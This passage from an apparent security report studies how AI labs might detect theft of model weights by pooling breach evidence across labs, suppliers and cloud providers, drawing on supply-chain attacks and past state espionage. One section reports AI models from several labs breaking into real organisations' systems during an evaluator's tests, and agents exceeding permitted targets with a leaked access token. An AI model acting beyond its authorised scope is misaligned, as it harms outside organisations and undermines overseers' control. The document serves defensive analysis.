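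Published details of a breach can help a supplier's customers discover that they were affected, as a case from outside AI shows. In August 2025 attackers misused Salesloft Drift, a tool for sales teams, to get at its customers' data. Salesloft did not tell the software company Elastic that it was among the victims. But after Salesloft disclosed the incident and Google's investigators described the attackers' activity, Elastic checked for itself and found that the tool had exposed one of its email accounts. A lab that uses a breached supplier therefore has good reason to search its records even if the supplier has not notified it.

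### LiteLLM and Mercor

LiteLLM is a widely used open-source package that lets one program send requests to many companies' AI models. On 24 March 2026 somebody uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a widely used security scanner that they ran automatically on their code and that somebody had already compromised.

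The malware searched each machine for database passwords, server login keys, and credentials for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, then sent them to a domain that looked like LiteLLM's. In one of the two versions, it ran whenever Python started, even if the user's program never called LiteLLM. 4o4-ai reports that people discovered the attack only because a bug in the malware crashed a machine, and that the attack might otherwise have stayed hidden for days or weeks. This account is third-hand, since the site cites a Mozilla AI post that cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, but it would explain the fast discovery.

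Warnings also spread quickly. About eleven hours after the first upload, Coopersmith (2026) told a public security mailing list about the poisoned versions in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* and connected them to Trivy. LiteLLM published the name of a malicious file, two domains to look for, and scripts that search a company's build records for the poisoned versions. Any lab could run the search without telling anyone it was worried.

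In the estimate, a poisoned package has a match probability (*q*) close to 1, because every victim installs the same file and contacts the same domain. Public indicators also bring the chance of sharing (*s*) close to 1. The remaining factor is the lab's own records. Both scripts searched only the current day's jobs by default, so anyone who ran them a week later had to change the dates. They also skipped, without warning, any job whose log they could not fetch. A result of "no matches found" could therefore mean that the evidence had expired, which a hurried analyst might not realise.

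One victim was Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers. In a closing statement on 25 June, Mercor (2026) confirmed that the attack had reached it through LiteLLM and said it had discovered the activity quickly. The public warnings may have helped, since they appeared on the day of the attack.

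Mercor also sent the experts a letter about the loss of their personal information. The letter, *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), calls LiteLLM a code scanning tool, a term that better describes Trivy. A security team that relied on the letter alone might search for the wrong software.

It is less clear what the labs lost. Fortune mentioned unconfirmed reports that the attackers had obtained datasets belonging to Mercor's customers and information about those customers' secret projects. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic into what the breach had exposed. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026), which repeats reporting by WIRED. Benzinga reported that OpenAI continued its projects while it checked whether the breach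 had exposed its datasets. All three labs knew of the breach within about two weeks of the attack, but a supplier's customers may learn of a breach long before they learn what the attackers took.

No state is known to have taken part in the attack. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* links the poisoned package to a criminal group called TeamPCP and reports that another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have Mercor's data.

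A training dataset can reveal much about how a lab builds its models, but it doesn't contain the weights. In its account of the Mercor leak, the security company Halborn also discusses unauthorised use of Anthropic's Mythos model. This may be the April episode in which contractors obtained a key to Mythos Preview but not its weights.

In two other incidents, poisoned packages reached part of OpenAI's own software production, which neither the Mixpanel nor the Mercor breach is known to have done. A compromised version of Axios, a software library, exposed the automated process OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps. The digital signature lets a computer verify that an app comes from OpenAI. Later in 2026, an attack on a set of packages called TanStack affected OpenAI's signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. OpenAI found no malicious software signed with its keys in either case.

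A lab can avoid many such attacks by fixing the exact version of every package it uses. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made bundle of the software, used fixed versions and was not compromised.

### Four labs in one company's tests

Evaluators often test models before release, with some safeguards switched off. One evaluator, Irregular, is a Tel Aviv start-up with roughly 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during Irregular's tests.

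The models themselves carried out the break-ins. No state or other outside attacker took part, and this was not a theft from the labs. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports no evidence that anyone breached customers' systems or leaked their data. The case is useful here because one supplier's mistake affected four labs, and the dates show how the labs found out.

Irregular had asked the models to attack fictional companies in a simulated network. The network was connected to the internet, although the labs believed it was not. One fictional company had the same name as a real website, and models from several labs attacked that website.

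| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April and May | Models attack real systems during the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins searching 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents, all connected with Irregular's tests |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three organisations |
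| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI and mentions incidents at other labs |
| End of July | Irregular notifies Google |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| 4 and 5 August | OpenAI and then Meta disclose their incidents |
| 18 September | Google confirms its own |

Hugging Face detected and contained its intruder without help, and OpenAI later traced the attack to its own models. Some press accounts, including The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), connect that attack with Irregular, but OpenAI (2026) describes it as separate. OpenAI's disclosure of the attack nevertheless prompted Anthropic's search. Two days after receiving Anthropic's findings, Irregular told OpenAI about an incident that OpenAI had not known of. The disclosure had apparently helped OpenAI learn of this incident within eight days.

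Anthropic looked for a kind of behaviour, a model reaching the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed, without a file hash or domain to search for. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six such runs, or about one in 23,500. This is decent evidence that a lab that has kept its records can find an old incident from a description of what happened elsewhere. A human intruder would be harder to find because he can delete records, which the models evidently did not do.

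Before that search, though, nobody had noticed the break-ins for two to three months. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected them. Irregular says it also missed them because its logs are full of attacks by design, so monitoring software flags nearly everything, and because the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. An intruder in an evaluator's network might go unnoticed for the same reasons.

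Better monitoring can help shared evaluators detect unauthorised activity. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests several labs' models, began an evaluation on 25 July in which agents went beyond their permitted targets. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. In those tests, an OpenAI model used an access token for the code-sharing site GitHub that another lab's agent had left publicly accessible. A stolen token could similarly link two labs through a shared evaluator.

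Irregular told its customers what it knew fairly quickly. Meta said it learned of its incident from Irregular (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). Disclosure to everyone else took longer. Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the public heard of the incidents one lab at a time, although they had a common cause. Google did not think it needed to make its incident public, because its model had done no damage, but it made sure the three affected companies knew.

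Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected any other clients, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. It also timed its report to follow its customers' statements. A small supplier that depends on a few large labs has an obvious reason to let them decide when to disclose an incident. The labs it serves may therefore learn of an intrusion within days, while a lab that uses a different evaluator has to wait for news reports. Irregular itself wants companies to agree in advance on how to share evidence such as transcripts.

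An attacker who broke into Irregular might have been able to question an unreleased model without its usual safeguards, and a state would probably value that access. Stealing the weights would still have taken more work, because Anthropic ran the evaluations on dedicated machines with no access to the company's sensitive internal systems.

### Which labs share a cloud

A lab that rents servers from a cloud provider may store its weights there. The provider records who signs in to the lab's account, which keys open which stored files and how much data leaves. If somebody signs in as an administrator at two of the provider's client labs from the same internet address, the provider has a record of both sign-ins even if neither lab noticed. The provider usually sees much less of what happens inside a rented server, so an intruder's program may show up only in the lab's own logs.

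In 2023 a Chinese espionage group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email in Microsoft's cloud. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's 2024 report, the State Department was the first to notice, using extra logs it had paid for and an alert its own staff had written. The investigation that followed found that the group had entered mailboxes at 22 organisations. Microsoft could search for the group across its customers, which no single customer could do, but it started only after the State Department had detected the intrusion.

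The table below lists the labs' main arrangements that companies had announced or the press had reported by the end of 2025. Many of the contracts run for several years and should still apply in late 2026, but labs have been adding capacity so quickly that the list is probably incomplete by now.

| Lab | Its own data centres | Capacity rented from |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes, and it rents capacity to others | Mainly itself |
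| Meta | Yes | CoreWeave and Google |
| xAI | Yes, the Colossus sites around Memphis | Oracle |
| OpenAI | Under construction with partners | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon |
| Anthropic | Planned with the data-centre company Fluidstack | Amazon, Google and Microsoft |

OpenAI and Anthropic have three providers in common, so they are the best placed for this kind of comparison. Google is its own provider, so if an intruder copies Gemini's weights from its storage, no outside company has a record of the sign-in, and discovering the theft depends on Google's staff. Google could still check its customers' accounts for signs of an intruder found on its own network, or check its own network for signs of one found in a customer's account. But those customers are also its rivals, and they may not want Google searching their records beyond what their contracts allow.

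A shared cloud provider can't include Meta or xAI in its comparison of labs to the extent that they keep their weights in their own buildings. Renting machines from the provider doesn't change this if a lab uses them for something else, and labs seldom announce where they keep which weights. Anthropic's isolated clusters for sensitive models may also leave a provider with fewer sign-ins to compare. But a provider that serves a model to customers normally needs a copy of its weights, so each additional provider adds both another observer and another place from which somebody could steal them.

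A large cloud provider also hosts banks, software firms and government departments, so other labs are only a tiny part of what it can compare. Removing all the other labs from the comparison made almost no difference to the estimate. A lab that moves into its own data centre loses the chance that its provider will recognise an intruder from an attack on a bank. This probably matters more than losing the comparison with rival labs.

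An intruder can also steal a lab's weights through a provider. Someone who controls the provider's management systems might read stored files directly, and might also be able to alter the lab's record of who opened them, because that record comes from the same provider. Labs can encrypt stored weights with keys that the provider does not hold, but a server has to decrypt them at some point to run the model.

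### How far a supplier is from the weights

A shared supplier is probably the most likely way for one attacker to reach several labs. The attacker needs to break into it only once, and the Irregular case shows that a single company of 45 people can be connected to four labs. But the attacker can still choose to go after only one of them.

Attackers have made such choices even when they spread malware widely. In 2019 the security company Kaspersky described Operation ShadowHammer, in which attackers hid a backdoor in an update tool for ASUS computers. More than 57,000 users of Kaspersky's software had installed the backdoored version. The malware contained a list of about 600 machines and downloaded further tools only on those, but investigators could find the backdoored file on any computer that had installed it. Someone who poisons a package to reach a single lab runs the same risk of discovery.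 He avoids that risk if he steals one contractor's password at a hiring firm and uses it only at the lab he wants.

If an attacker enters a lab using the password to a supplier's account, that account appears in both the supplier's records and the lab's, even if he writes new malware and rents new servers for the attack. The supplier can then tell the lab which login to look for. The attacker avoids this link only if he takes information from the supplier, such as a list of engineers, and then gets into the lab some other way.

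In this illustrative example, each of four other labs has, as before, a 0.2 chance of noticing and keeping a trace and a 0.5 chance of sharing it. The supplier has a 0.3 chance of noticing and, because it has a contract with the lab, a 0.8 chance of telling the lab. The match probability is 0.8 if the attacker enters through the supplier's package or account, and 0.1 if he only takes information. The table gives the chance of a useful trace, leaving out the chances that the lab searches its records (*r*) and proves that weights left (*e*).

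| How the attacker uses the supplier | From another lab | From the supplier | From either |
|---|---|---|---|
| To enter all five labs | 28.4% | 19.2% | 42.1% |
| To enter one lab | 0% | 19.2% | 19.2% |
| To gather information, before entering one lab another way | 0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

If the attacker targets only one lab, detection depends entirely on the supplier, because the other labs have no evidence to add. Doubling the supplier's chance of noticing would double the result in the last two rows. A lab can raise that chance by paying for better monitoring at its suppliers or by refusing to use suppliers without it. The 0.3 assumed for that chance is a guess. Mixpanel noticed its intruder within about a day, while Irregular missed its models' break-ins until Anthropic pointed them out.

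All this assumes that the supplier offers a way to the weights, and the public evidence for that becomes thinner with each step.

| Step | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| An attacker enters a supplier that labs use | Strong: Mixpanel and Mercor both confirmed it |
| He takes data that belongs to a lab | Strong for OpenAI's customer details at Mixpanel, unconfirmed for labs' datasets at Mercor |
| He gets into a lab's own systems | Some: poisoned packages twice affected how OpenAI signs its apps |
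| He reaches the systems that hold the weights | None |
| He copies the weights | None |

The lack of evidence for the last two steps is only mildly reassuring, because criminals and spies behave differently after a breach. Extortionists tell their victims what they have taken to get them to pay. Mercor's customers could have learned of the breach from Lapsus$ even if every company involved had missed it. A state that took cloud keys from the same machines would have no reason to announce it, and might wait months before using them.

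## Checking the estimate against earlier espionage on small groups of firms

Before frontier AI models existed, states stole secrets that only a few companies held, such as source code, chip designs and the keys to a widely used login system. Investigators have described several of these operations in enough detail to compare them with the estimate. The most important details in each case are how evidence from one victim reached another and whether that depended on the attacker reusing something.

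### Google and Operation Aurora

In mid-December 2009 Google detected an intrusion into its corporate network. *A new approach to China* (2010), the company's statement of 12 January, traced the attack to China and reported that the intruders had stolen intellectual property and had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. The security company McAfee later named the campaign Operation Aurora. *Hack Against Google Prompts Search Giant to Stop Censoring Chinese Search Results* (2010), from Krebs on Security, reported that the other companies were in a wide range of businesses and that Google was still notifying them.

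The *New York Times* reported how Google had found the other victims, citing a government consultant who had spoken to the investigators. Google's engineers got into a computer in Taiwan that they suspected was the source of the attacks. On it they saw traces of break-ins at 33 or more other companies, including Adobe, Northrop Grumman and Juniper Networks.

If this account is right, Google didn't have to match evidence from different victims. It got something close to a list of them from the attackers' own machine, so it knew whom to contact. A single mistake by the attackers, running many break-ins from the same computer, was enough. Few companies could copy the method, though, because entering someone else's computer without permission is usually illegal, even if that computer has been used in attacks. The firm that hosts the server, or a police force with a warrant, can lawfully search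 it.

Google also didn't need to know who the attackers were. It was already warning people whose accounts the attackers might have entered when *In Rebuke of China, Focus Falls on Cybersecurity* (Helft and Markoff, 2010) reported that it was still unclear who was responsible.

Adobe announced its own intrusion on the same day as Google and said it had learned of it on 2 January, two to three weeks after Google's discovery. It is not public whether a warning from Google led Adobe to the intrusion. Press accounts usually date the start of the campaign to mid-2009, so the intruders may have been inside some companies for months. Google had established a theft, but Adobe said it had no evidence that the intruders had taken sensitive information.

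The attackers used a zero-day in Internet Explorer, and in 2012 Symantec linked the same group to a series of later zero-day attacks that shared components. Even a group equipped with zero-days apparently reused components across its attacks.

### Chimera, the chipmakers and an airline

The closest parallel to a theft of weights comes from the chip industry. The *Chimera APT Threat Report* (2020), by the Taiwanese security company CyCraft, describes attacks in 2018 and 2019 on several chip companies at the Hsinchu science park in Taiwan. CyCraft examined more than 30,000 computers and concluded that one group, which it named Chimera and suspected was Chinese, had carried out all the attacks. The report describes two of the victims in detail without naming them.

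| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | CyCraft, which already monitored its systems | The company, while upgrading its network |
| Intruder active | 9 to 10 December 2019 | 7 October 2018 to 18 November 2019 |
| Computers compromised | 15 | 24 |
| Accounts compromised | 6 | 8 |
| Control servers found | 8 | 5 |

The same group stayed inside one company for about two days and the other for more than thirteen months. CyCraft attributes the difference to its monitoring. If so, *d* (the chance that a target notices and keeps a trace) varies greatly between companies in the same industry facing the same attacker. Evidence was also lost because monitoring started late at company B, and CyCraft never established how the group first got in.

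Both companies had the same two unusual programs on their systems. One installed a master password on the servers that check logins, so the intruders could sign in as anyone while ordinary passwords still worked. The other was an old copy of RAR, a common file-compression program, which the group used to pack up what it stole. It differed from the genuine version by one byte. CyCraft didn't know why, but the change gave the file its own hash, whereas the hash of an unaltered copy would have matched files on computers all over the world that the group had never touched.

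CyCraft found a third program, a remote-control tool disguised as Google's updater, at company A and at other chip companies. At the time, VirusTotal, the public database of suspicious files, had no record of it. Comparing the victims was possible only because CyCraft was working for several of them.

The group also broke into NXP, a large Dutch chipmaker. The Dutch newspaper NRC revealed this in November 2023, citing "several sources" familiar with the incident, according to Slashdot's *Hackers Spent 2+ Years Looting Secrets of Chipmaker NXP Before Being Detected*, which quotes Ars Technica. The intruders had access from late 2017 to early 2020. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese hackers steal chip designs from major Dutch semiconductor company* reports that they first got in using passwords from earlier data leaks.

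NXP's discovery of its breach began with an investigation at the airline Transavia, a subsidiary of KLM. Hackers got into Transavia's reservation systems in September 2019, and the airline noticed that autumn and brought in the security company Fox-IT. According to the Dutch-language IT magazine Computable, Fox-IT's specialists saw the hackers connecting from Transavia's systems to internet addresses in Eindhoven, where NXP has its headquarters. According to van Gerven, in *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP's network for two years*, the connections ran the other way, from NXP's addresses. In both accounts, the airline's investigators found addresses that led to NXP. NXP also hired Fox-IT in early 2020.

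NXP's annual report for 2019 supports the dates. In it, the company told investors that it had learned in January 2020 that some of its systems were compromised. The warning therefore reached NXP three or four months after the break-in at the airline, when the intruders had been in NXP's systems for about two years. SC Media's *NXP subjected to years-long hack* states that NXP would not have detected the attack without the one on Transavia. Nobody can know that, but it is plausible because NXP had failed to notice the intruders for so long.

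An internet address of this kind is more useful than a hash because a public register often shows who owns it, so the investigators could go to one company and tell it where to look. If Fox-IT had found only a strange program at Transavia, it would have had to guess which other companies might have it too. The chance of sharing (*s*) is therefore high when investigators find such an address, even if the two victims have nothing to do with each other.

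Evidence from other chipmakers could probably have helped NXP find its intruders, but it came too late. IO+'s *Chinese cyber espionage exposes years-long grip on Dutch chip giant* counts seven Taiwanese chip companies among the group's victims. After Fox-IT and its parent company NCC Group published their findings in January 2021, CyCraft's *Threat Attribution* compared them with CyCraft's own. Three file hashes were identical, 42 of 67 techniques appeared in both sets of attacks, and no domains matched. Anyone could have used two of the three files, so most of the evidence from the hashes came from the third, a program for uploading stolen data to cloud storage. A search for the Taiwanese hashes might therefore have exposed the intruders in Europe, but CyCraft published its report only after NXP had found them. An airline helped expose the intruders before any of the seven chipmakers did,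 which fits the estimate's finding that the number of similar firms matters little.

The match also depended on luck. Chimera had a second assignment, collecting passenger records, and apparently did not keep the two operations separate. If the team that robbed NXP had worked on nothing else, there would have been no Transavia intrusion to link to it. Attackers have also become better at hiding where they connect from. *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices*, an advisory from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and foreign partners, describes a widespread shift towards routing attacks through networks of hacked devices. In a similar case today, investigators may trace the connection only to somebody's home router.

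Other parts of Chimera's work were specific to each victim. SC Media's *Hackers hijacked cloud accounts of high-tech and aviation firms* describes how the group got into one company's online storage, found a document explaining how staff connect to the internal network, and used it to sign in within an hour. That step could not have left a trace at any other victim. Once inside the network, the group went back to its usual tools.

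How much NXP lost is still unclear. SC Media reports that the company confirmed the loss of intellectual property but thought there was little risk of anyone copying its designs from the stolen material. Van Gerven mentions large amounts of sensitive data but does not say clearly which designs or software were taken. The intruders had compressed and encrypted the files before uploading them to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, so traffic records would show how much data was uploaded but not what it contained.

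An AI lab might do better on this point because weights are so large. In one command CyCraft recovered from company B, the group split its archives into 71-megabyte pieces. A two-terabyte model would need about 27,000 of them. The command also named the file the group was packing, so a lab that records the commands run on its servers could learn whether a thief had accessed the weights.

NXP's case also shows that a lack of public evidence does not rule out theft. Chinese hackers stole from the company, but for nearly four years its annual reports disclosed only a compromise, with no named attacker and no material damage. Fox-IT's report mentioned only an unnamed European semiconductor company.

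### One Russian group at the vaccine laboratories

In July 2020 the British, Canadian and American governments accused a Russian group called APT29, or Cozy Bear, of attacking organisations developing COVID-19 vaccines. NCSC's *APT29 targets COVID-19 vaccine development* (2020) calls the group almost certainly part of the Russian intelligence services. It says the targets were in all three countries but does not name them or say how many there were.

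According to the full advisory, the group scanned its targets' internet addresses and used publicly available exploits, which are ready-made attacks on known flaws, against the systems it found. It then used two programs of its own, WellMess and WellMail. An investigator who saw only the scanning could have attributed it to any of thousands of people. WellMess was much rarer, so if two laboratories both found it, they had good reason to suspect a single attacker.

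Malware can therefore be called "custom" because few others have it, as with APT29's program, even if it was not made for one victim. PwC's *How WellMess malware has been used to target COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) notes that Japanese researchers had reported the program in mid-2018, two years before the advisory. Even for the vaccine, about as urgent a target as a state could have in 2020, APT29 used an updated version of a known program.

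The agencies have not explained how they connected the laboratories. NCSC notes that the certificates WellMess used to encrypt its connections shared some details, which defenders could use to find more samples and servers. An agency could then start from one infected laboratory and find servers that were controlling infections at others. The agencies may also have had secret sources, since they evidently knew more than Kaspersky did. In Global Security Mag's *NCSC report on APT group CozyBear* (2020), a Kaspersky researcher says his company had been tracking new WellMess servers for months but had not seen the overlaps that would tie them to a known group.

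There is little public evidence that the group succeeded. The agencies thought it highly likely that APT29 intended to steal vaccine research. *Officials accuse the Kremlin of cyberattacks on COVID-19 vaccine-related targets* (Alliance for Securing Democracy, 2020) reports that officials suggested the attacks had not been hugely successful. Three governments linked attacks on several laboratories to one group but did not publicly establish a theft.

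NCSC's *Further TTPs associated with SVR cyber actors* (2021) reports that the attackers appeared to react to publication by switching methods, including to Sliver, an open-source tool. Many other people use Sliver, so a match on it is much weaker evidence than a match on WellMess, the attackers' older program. The security company RiskIQ later found WellMess servers still in use, according to Cybersecurity Help's *APT29 still actively serving WellMess malware used in cyberespionage campaign*, but couldn't tell whom the group was targeting with them. RiskIQ also said that signs of WellMess were rare because APT29 used it so selectively.

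### RSA, robbed on the way to Lockheed Martin

In 2011 attackers broke into RSA, an American security company, and stole information that helped them get into other companies. RSA made SecurID tokens, small devices that show an employee a new login code every minute. Each token computes its codes from a secret number called a seed, so anyone who has the seed and knows whose token uses it can compute the same codes.

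The attackers sent small groups of RSA employees a spreadsheet about a recruitment plan. It exploited a zero-day in Adobe's Flash software and installed Poison Ivy, an old, free remote-control tool. RSA noticed the intrusion while it was still under way, and on 17 March it told customers that the intruders had taken information about SecurID. *Wired* reported ten years later that an analyst had traced the stolen SecurID seeds to a server at a hosting company, logged in and typed the command to delete them, seconds after the thieves had moved them.

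On 21 May the defence company Lockheed Martin detected an intruder on its network. One of its security managers later said that the intruder had signed in with a business partner's valid credentials, and that staff at first took him for a new colleague. He gave himself away by trying to open things unrelated to the supposed colleague's job. Lockheed said that the attackers took no customer, programme or employee data. On 6 June RSA confirmed that the attackers had used the information stolen in March. Press reports named two other defence companies, L-3 and Northrop Grumman, as possible targets.

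Two months before the attack on Lockheed, RSA warned its customers, including Lockheed, that a valid login code was no longer strong evidence of a user's identity. The warning contained no indicator to search for, such as a hash, and Lockheed detected the intruder from his behaviour. An AI lab that receives a similar warning from a supplier can watch the affected logins more closely, even without such an indicator.

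Other victims might have been able to warn RSA. In October 2011 the journalist Brian Krebs published a list of more than 760 organisations whose networks had contacted some of the control servers used in the RSA attack, a few of them as early as November 2010, four months before RSA's announcement. Krebs cautioned that the list included internet providers, whose customers may have been the real victims, and security firms that were studying the malware. Even if only a tenth of the entries were real victims, dozens of other organisations were attacked through the same servers as RSA, a supplier whose secrets were valuable enough to justify using a zero-day. In March 2012 the director of the NSA told the Senate that China was responsible for the theft at RSA.

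### The cases compared with the estimate

The table separates Chimera's attacks in Taiwan from the one on NXP because different investigators connected the victims in different ways.

| Case | Known targets | What recurred | Who noticed first | How the others came to light | Delay | Theft established? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Google and 20 to 33 others | Control server, browser flaw | Google | Google investigated the attackers' server, reportedly | Weeks after Google noticed, probably months after entry | At Google |
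| Chimera in Taiwan | Seven chip companies | Altered RAR file, master-password program | Not public; company B found its own intruder | CyCraft worked for several victims | Two days to thirteen months after entry | Probably, from the names of the files |
| Chimera at NXP | NXP and Transavia | A connection between the two networks | Transavia | Fox-IT followed the addresses | Over two years after entry | Yes, but not its extent |
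| Vaccine developers | Several, number not public | WellMess and WellMail | Not public | Government agencies, method not public | Not public | No |
| RSA and Lockheed Martin | RSA, Lockheed and perhaps two more | Stolen SecurID data, control servers | RSA | Lockheed detected its intruder itself | Two months after RSA's warning | At RSA |

The estimate can be applied to NXP, the only one of these companies that clearly learned of its intruder from an unrelated victim. The group that breached NXP had eight other known targets. If each had a 0.2 chance of keeping a trace and a 0.5 chance of sharing it, as assumed for an AI lab, and if every trace would have matched, NXP had a 57% chance of receiving at least one useful trace. It did receive one, which is consistent with the estimate but would also be consistent with a chance of 20% or 90%.

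In these cases, rival companies rarely passed traces directly to each other. Fox-IT, CyCraft and the government agencies connected the attacks because each had access to evidence from more than one victim. Google did so alone only by gaining access to the attackers' server. The estimate gives each target its own chance of sharing, but *s* may depend mostly on whether two victims use the same investigators. An AI lab would probably gain more from hiring a firm with many clients in other industries than from hiring a specialist in AI.

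Like the group behind the BRICKSTORM backdoor, APT29 and Chimera reused some of what they had used on earlier victims, but not all of it. APT29 used the same program against several laboratories, and Chimera changed its domains but kept a file. This partial reuse was enough for investigators to connect victims. It seems to have been normal even for attackers with strong backing and valuable targets, at least in known campaigns.

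### Why discovered campaigns overstate reuse

Reused tools make a theft easier to notice and let investigators connect it with other victims. A theft from a single company with new tools may never be discovered, and if it is, it looks like an isolated incident, so nobody groups it with Aurora. A collection of cases like Aurora would therefore show reuse every time, even if nine in ten state thefts involved none.

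Suppose *o* is the share of *discovered* campaigns that reuse tools, and *k* is how many times as likely investigators are to discover a campaign with reuse as one without. Then

true share that reuse tools = o / (o + k × (1 − o))

If *k* is 1, discovery doesn't depend on reuse and the public record is a fair sample. The estimate suggests how large *k* might be for weight theft. In its starting case, evidence from other victims reveals the theft in 22.8% of the campaigns that reuse everything and in none of the others. The robbed lab might also notice the theft without help, whether or not the campaign reuses anything. If the chance of that is 5%, investigators discover 26.7% of the campaigns with reuse and 5% of those without, so *k* is 5.3.

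The table assumes that four in five discovered campaigns reuse tools, and varies only the lab's chance of discovering a theft on its own. As before, the last column leaves out the chance that the lab searches its records and the chance that it proves the theft.

| Lab discovers the theft unaided | k | True share that reuse tools | Chance of a useful trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.9 | 68% | 62% |
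| 5% | 5.3 | 43% | 39% |
| 1% | 24 | 15% | 13% |
| 0.2% | 115 | 3% | 3% |

The public record is compatible with both a 62% and a 3% chance of a useful trace. The worse the labs are at noticing a theft, the more the known cases exaggerate how often attackers reuse their tools. The estimate's one-in-ten rate lies between the bottom two rows, so it fits labs that would almost never notice a theft by themselves. Someone who trusts the labs' monitoring more should also assume more reuse.

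Some reuse goes uncounted, which biases the record in the opposite direction. If ten companies find the same program and none publishes it, the record may show ten unrelated incidents or none. NXP's case would have looked isolated if Transavia had hired a firm that didn't follow up the addresses. This probably offsets only a small part of the distortion, because it affects campaigns that victims have already noticed.

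A group can also disappear from the sample by improving its methods. Fox-IT removed Chimera from its clients' networks in April 2020 and told SC Media some months later that it had seen no further sign of the group. The group may have stopped, or it may just as well have read the reports about itself and bought new tools. If so, its later thefts are missing from the count because nothing links them to the earlier ones.

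### Evidence that doesn't depend on victims noticing

The distortion would shrink if researchers could count thefts discovered by means unrelated to reuse. Attackers' own files are the best source, because they cover operations that no victim noticed. In February 2024, someone published chat messages, information about targets and other internal documents from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for state agencies.

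Suppose a leaked file of this kind described forty thefts. In ten of them the attackers reused tools from elsewhere, and security companies had already reported eight of those. In the other thirty the attackers built everything new, and only three were public. Investigators would have found 80% of the thefts with reuse and 10% of those without, so *k* would be 8. Reuse would appear in eight of the eleven public cases, although the true rate was one in four. Nobody seems to have published such a count for thefts from technology companies. A contractor like i-Soon also works on tight budgets for many customers, so it probably reuses its tools more than a team that a state would assign to steal frontier weights.

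Leaks can also reveal a theft to the victim. In February 2015 *The Intercept* reported, based on documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that British and American intelligence had broken into Gemalto, the world's largest maker of SIM cards, to obtain the keys that protect mobile calls. Gemalto checked its records and found two sophisticated attacks that it had noticed in 2010 but whose attackers it could not identify. It concluded that the operation had probably taken place, but denied that it could have led to a massive theft of keys.

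Gemalto resembled a frontier lab in that few companies held secrets of that kind and an attacker needed only a copy of them. No other victim reported matching traces of an attack. The company did not learn who had attacked it until one man leaked the information almost five years later, and it still disputed what the attackers had taken.

Intelligence agencies sometimes watch the thieves directly. The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2018 that Dutch intelligence had access to Cozy Bear's network from 2014 and watched the group attack American targets. An agency with such access sees operations whether or not they share tools, so its records would be a much less biased sample than the public evidence. The agency will rarely publish its records, but it could tell a lab that its weights have been stolen.

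A theft can also come to light when the stolen goods are used. In 2011 engineers from AMSC, an American company that made control software for wind turbines, found an unauthorised version of their program running on a turbine in China built by Sinovel, their largest customer. AMSC traced the leak to one of its own employees in Austria, and in 2018 an American jury convicted Sinovel of stealing trade secrets. The thief had left no evidence at other companies for AMSC to compare with its own. A state that ran a stolen model only on its own computers would also avoid this kind of discovery. If it sold access to the model or let a favoured company build on it, the lab would have a chance to recognise it.

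## Matching two incidents and pooling the evidence

In the earlier espionage cases, experienced investigators judged whether two victims had the same intruder. Two labs that compare notes have to make the same judgement, often with less evidence. They can use simple arithmetic to estimate how much a shared trace should raise the probability that the intruder was the same.

### How much a shared feature proves

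Suppose Birch, the AI lab from the first example, and a second lab called Cedar have each found an intruder's program on a server. Before looking at the details, an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that the same actor was behind both. Then she notices that both programs are disguised as printer software. In past cases where investigators knew the culprits, 60% of pairs of incidents by the same actor shared this feature, as did 3% of pairs by different actors.

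Out of 10,000 pairs like this one, a single actor is behind 500, and 300 of those share the disguise. Among the other 9,500 pairs, 285 share it by coincidence. The disguise therefore appears in 585 pairs, of which 300 have one actor, so the chance is now 51%. The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × (share of same-actor pairs with the feature / share of unrelated pairs with it)

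The odds start at 1 to 19, the ratio is 60/3 = 20, and the result is 20 to 19.

Next the analyst finds that both programs contact their servers every 47 minutes. If this feature is as strong as the first and independent of it, she multiplies by 20 again and gets odds of 400 to 19, or 95.5%. Independent means that among unrelated pairs with the same disguise, still only 3% have the same timing. But if the disguise and the timing are both default settings of one widely sold tool, any two of its buyers will share both features, and the timing adds almost no evidence.

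| How the second feature relates to the first | Ratio for the second feature | Chance of one actor |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20 | 95.5% |
| Partly dependent (shared by 90% of same-actor pairs and 30% of unrelated pairs that have the first feature) | 3 | 75.9% |
| Both are defaults of one tool | about 1 | about 51% |

An analyst who doesn't recognise the tool will report 95.5% and be wrong about half the time. Everything that every copy of Artex does is a default of this kind, including the folder it leaves on Windows machines.

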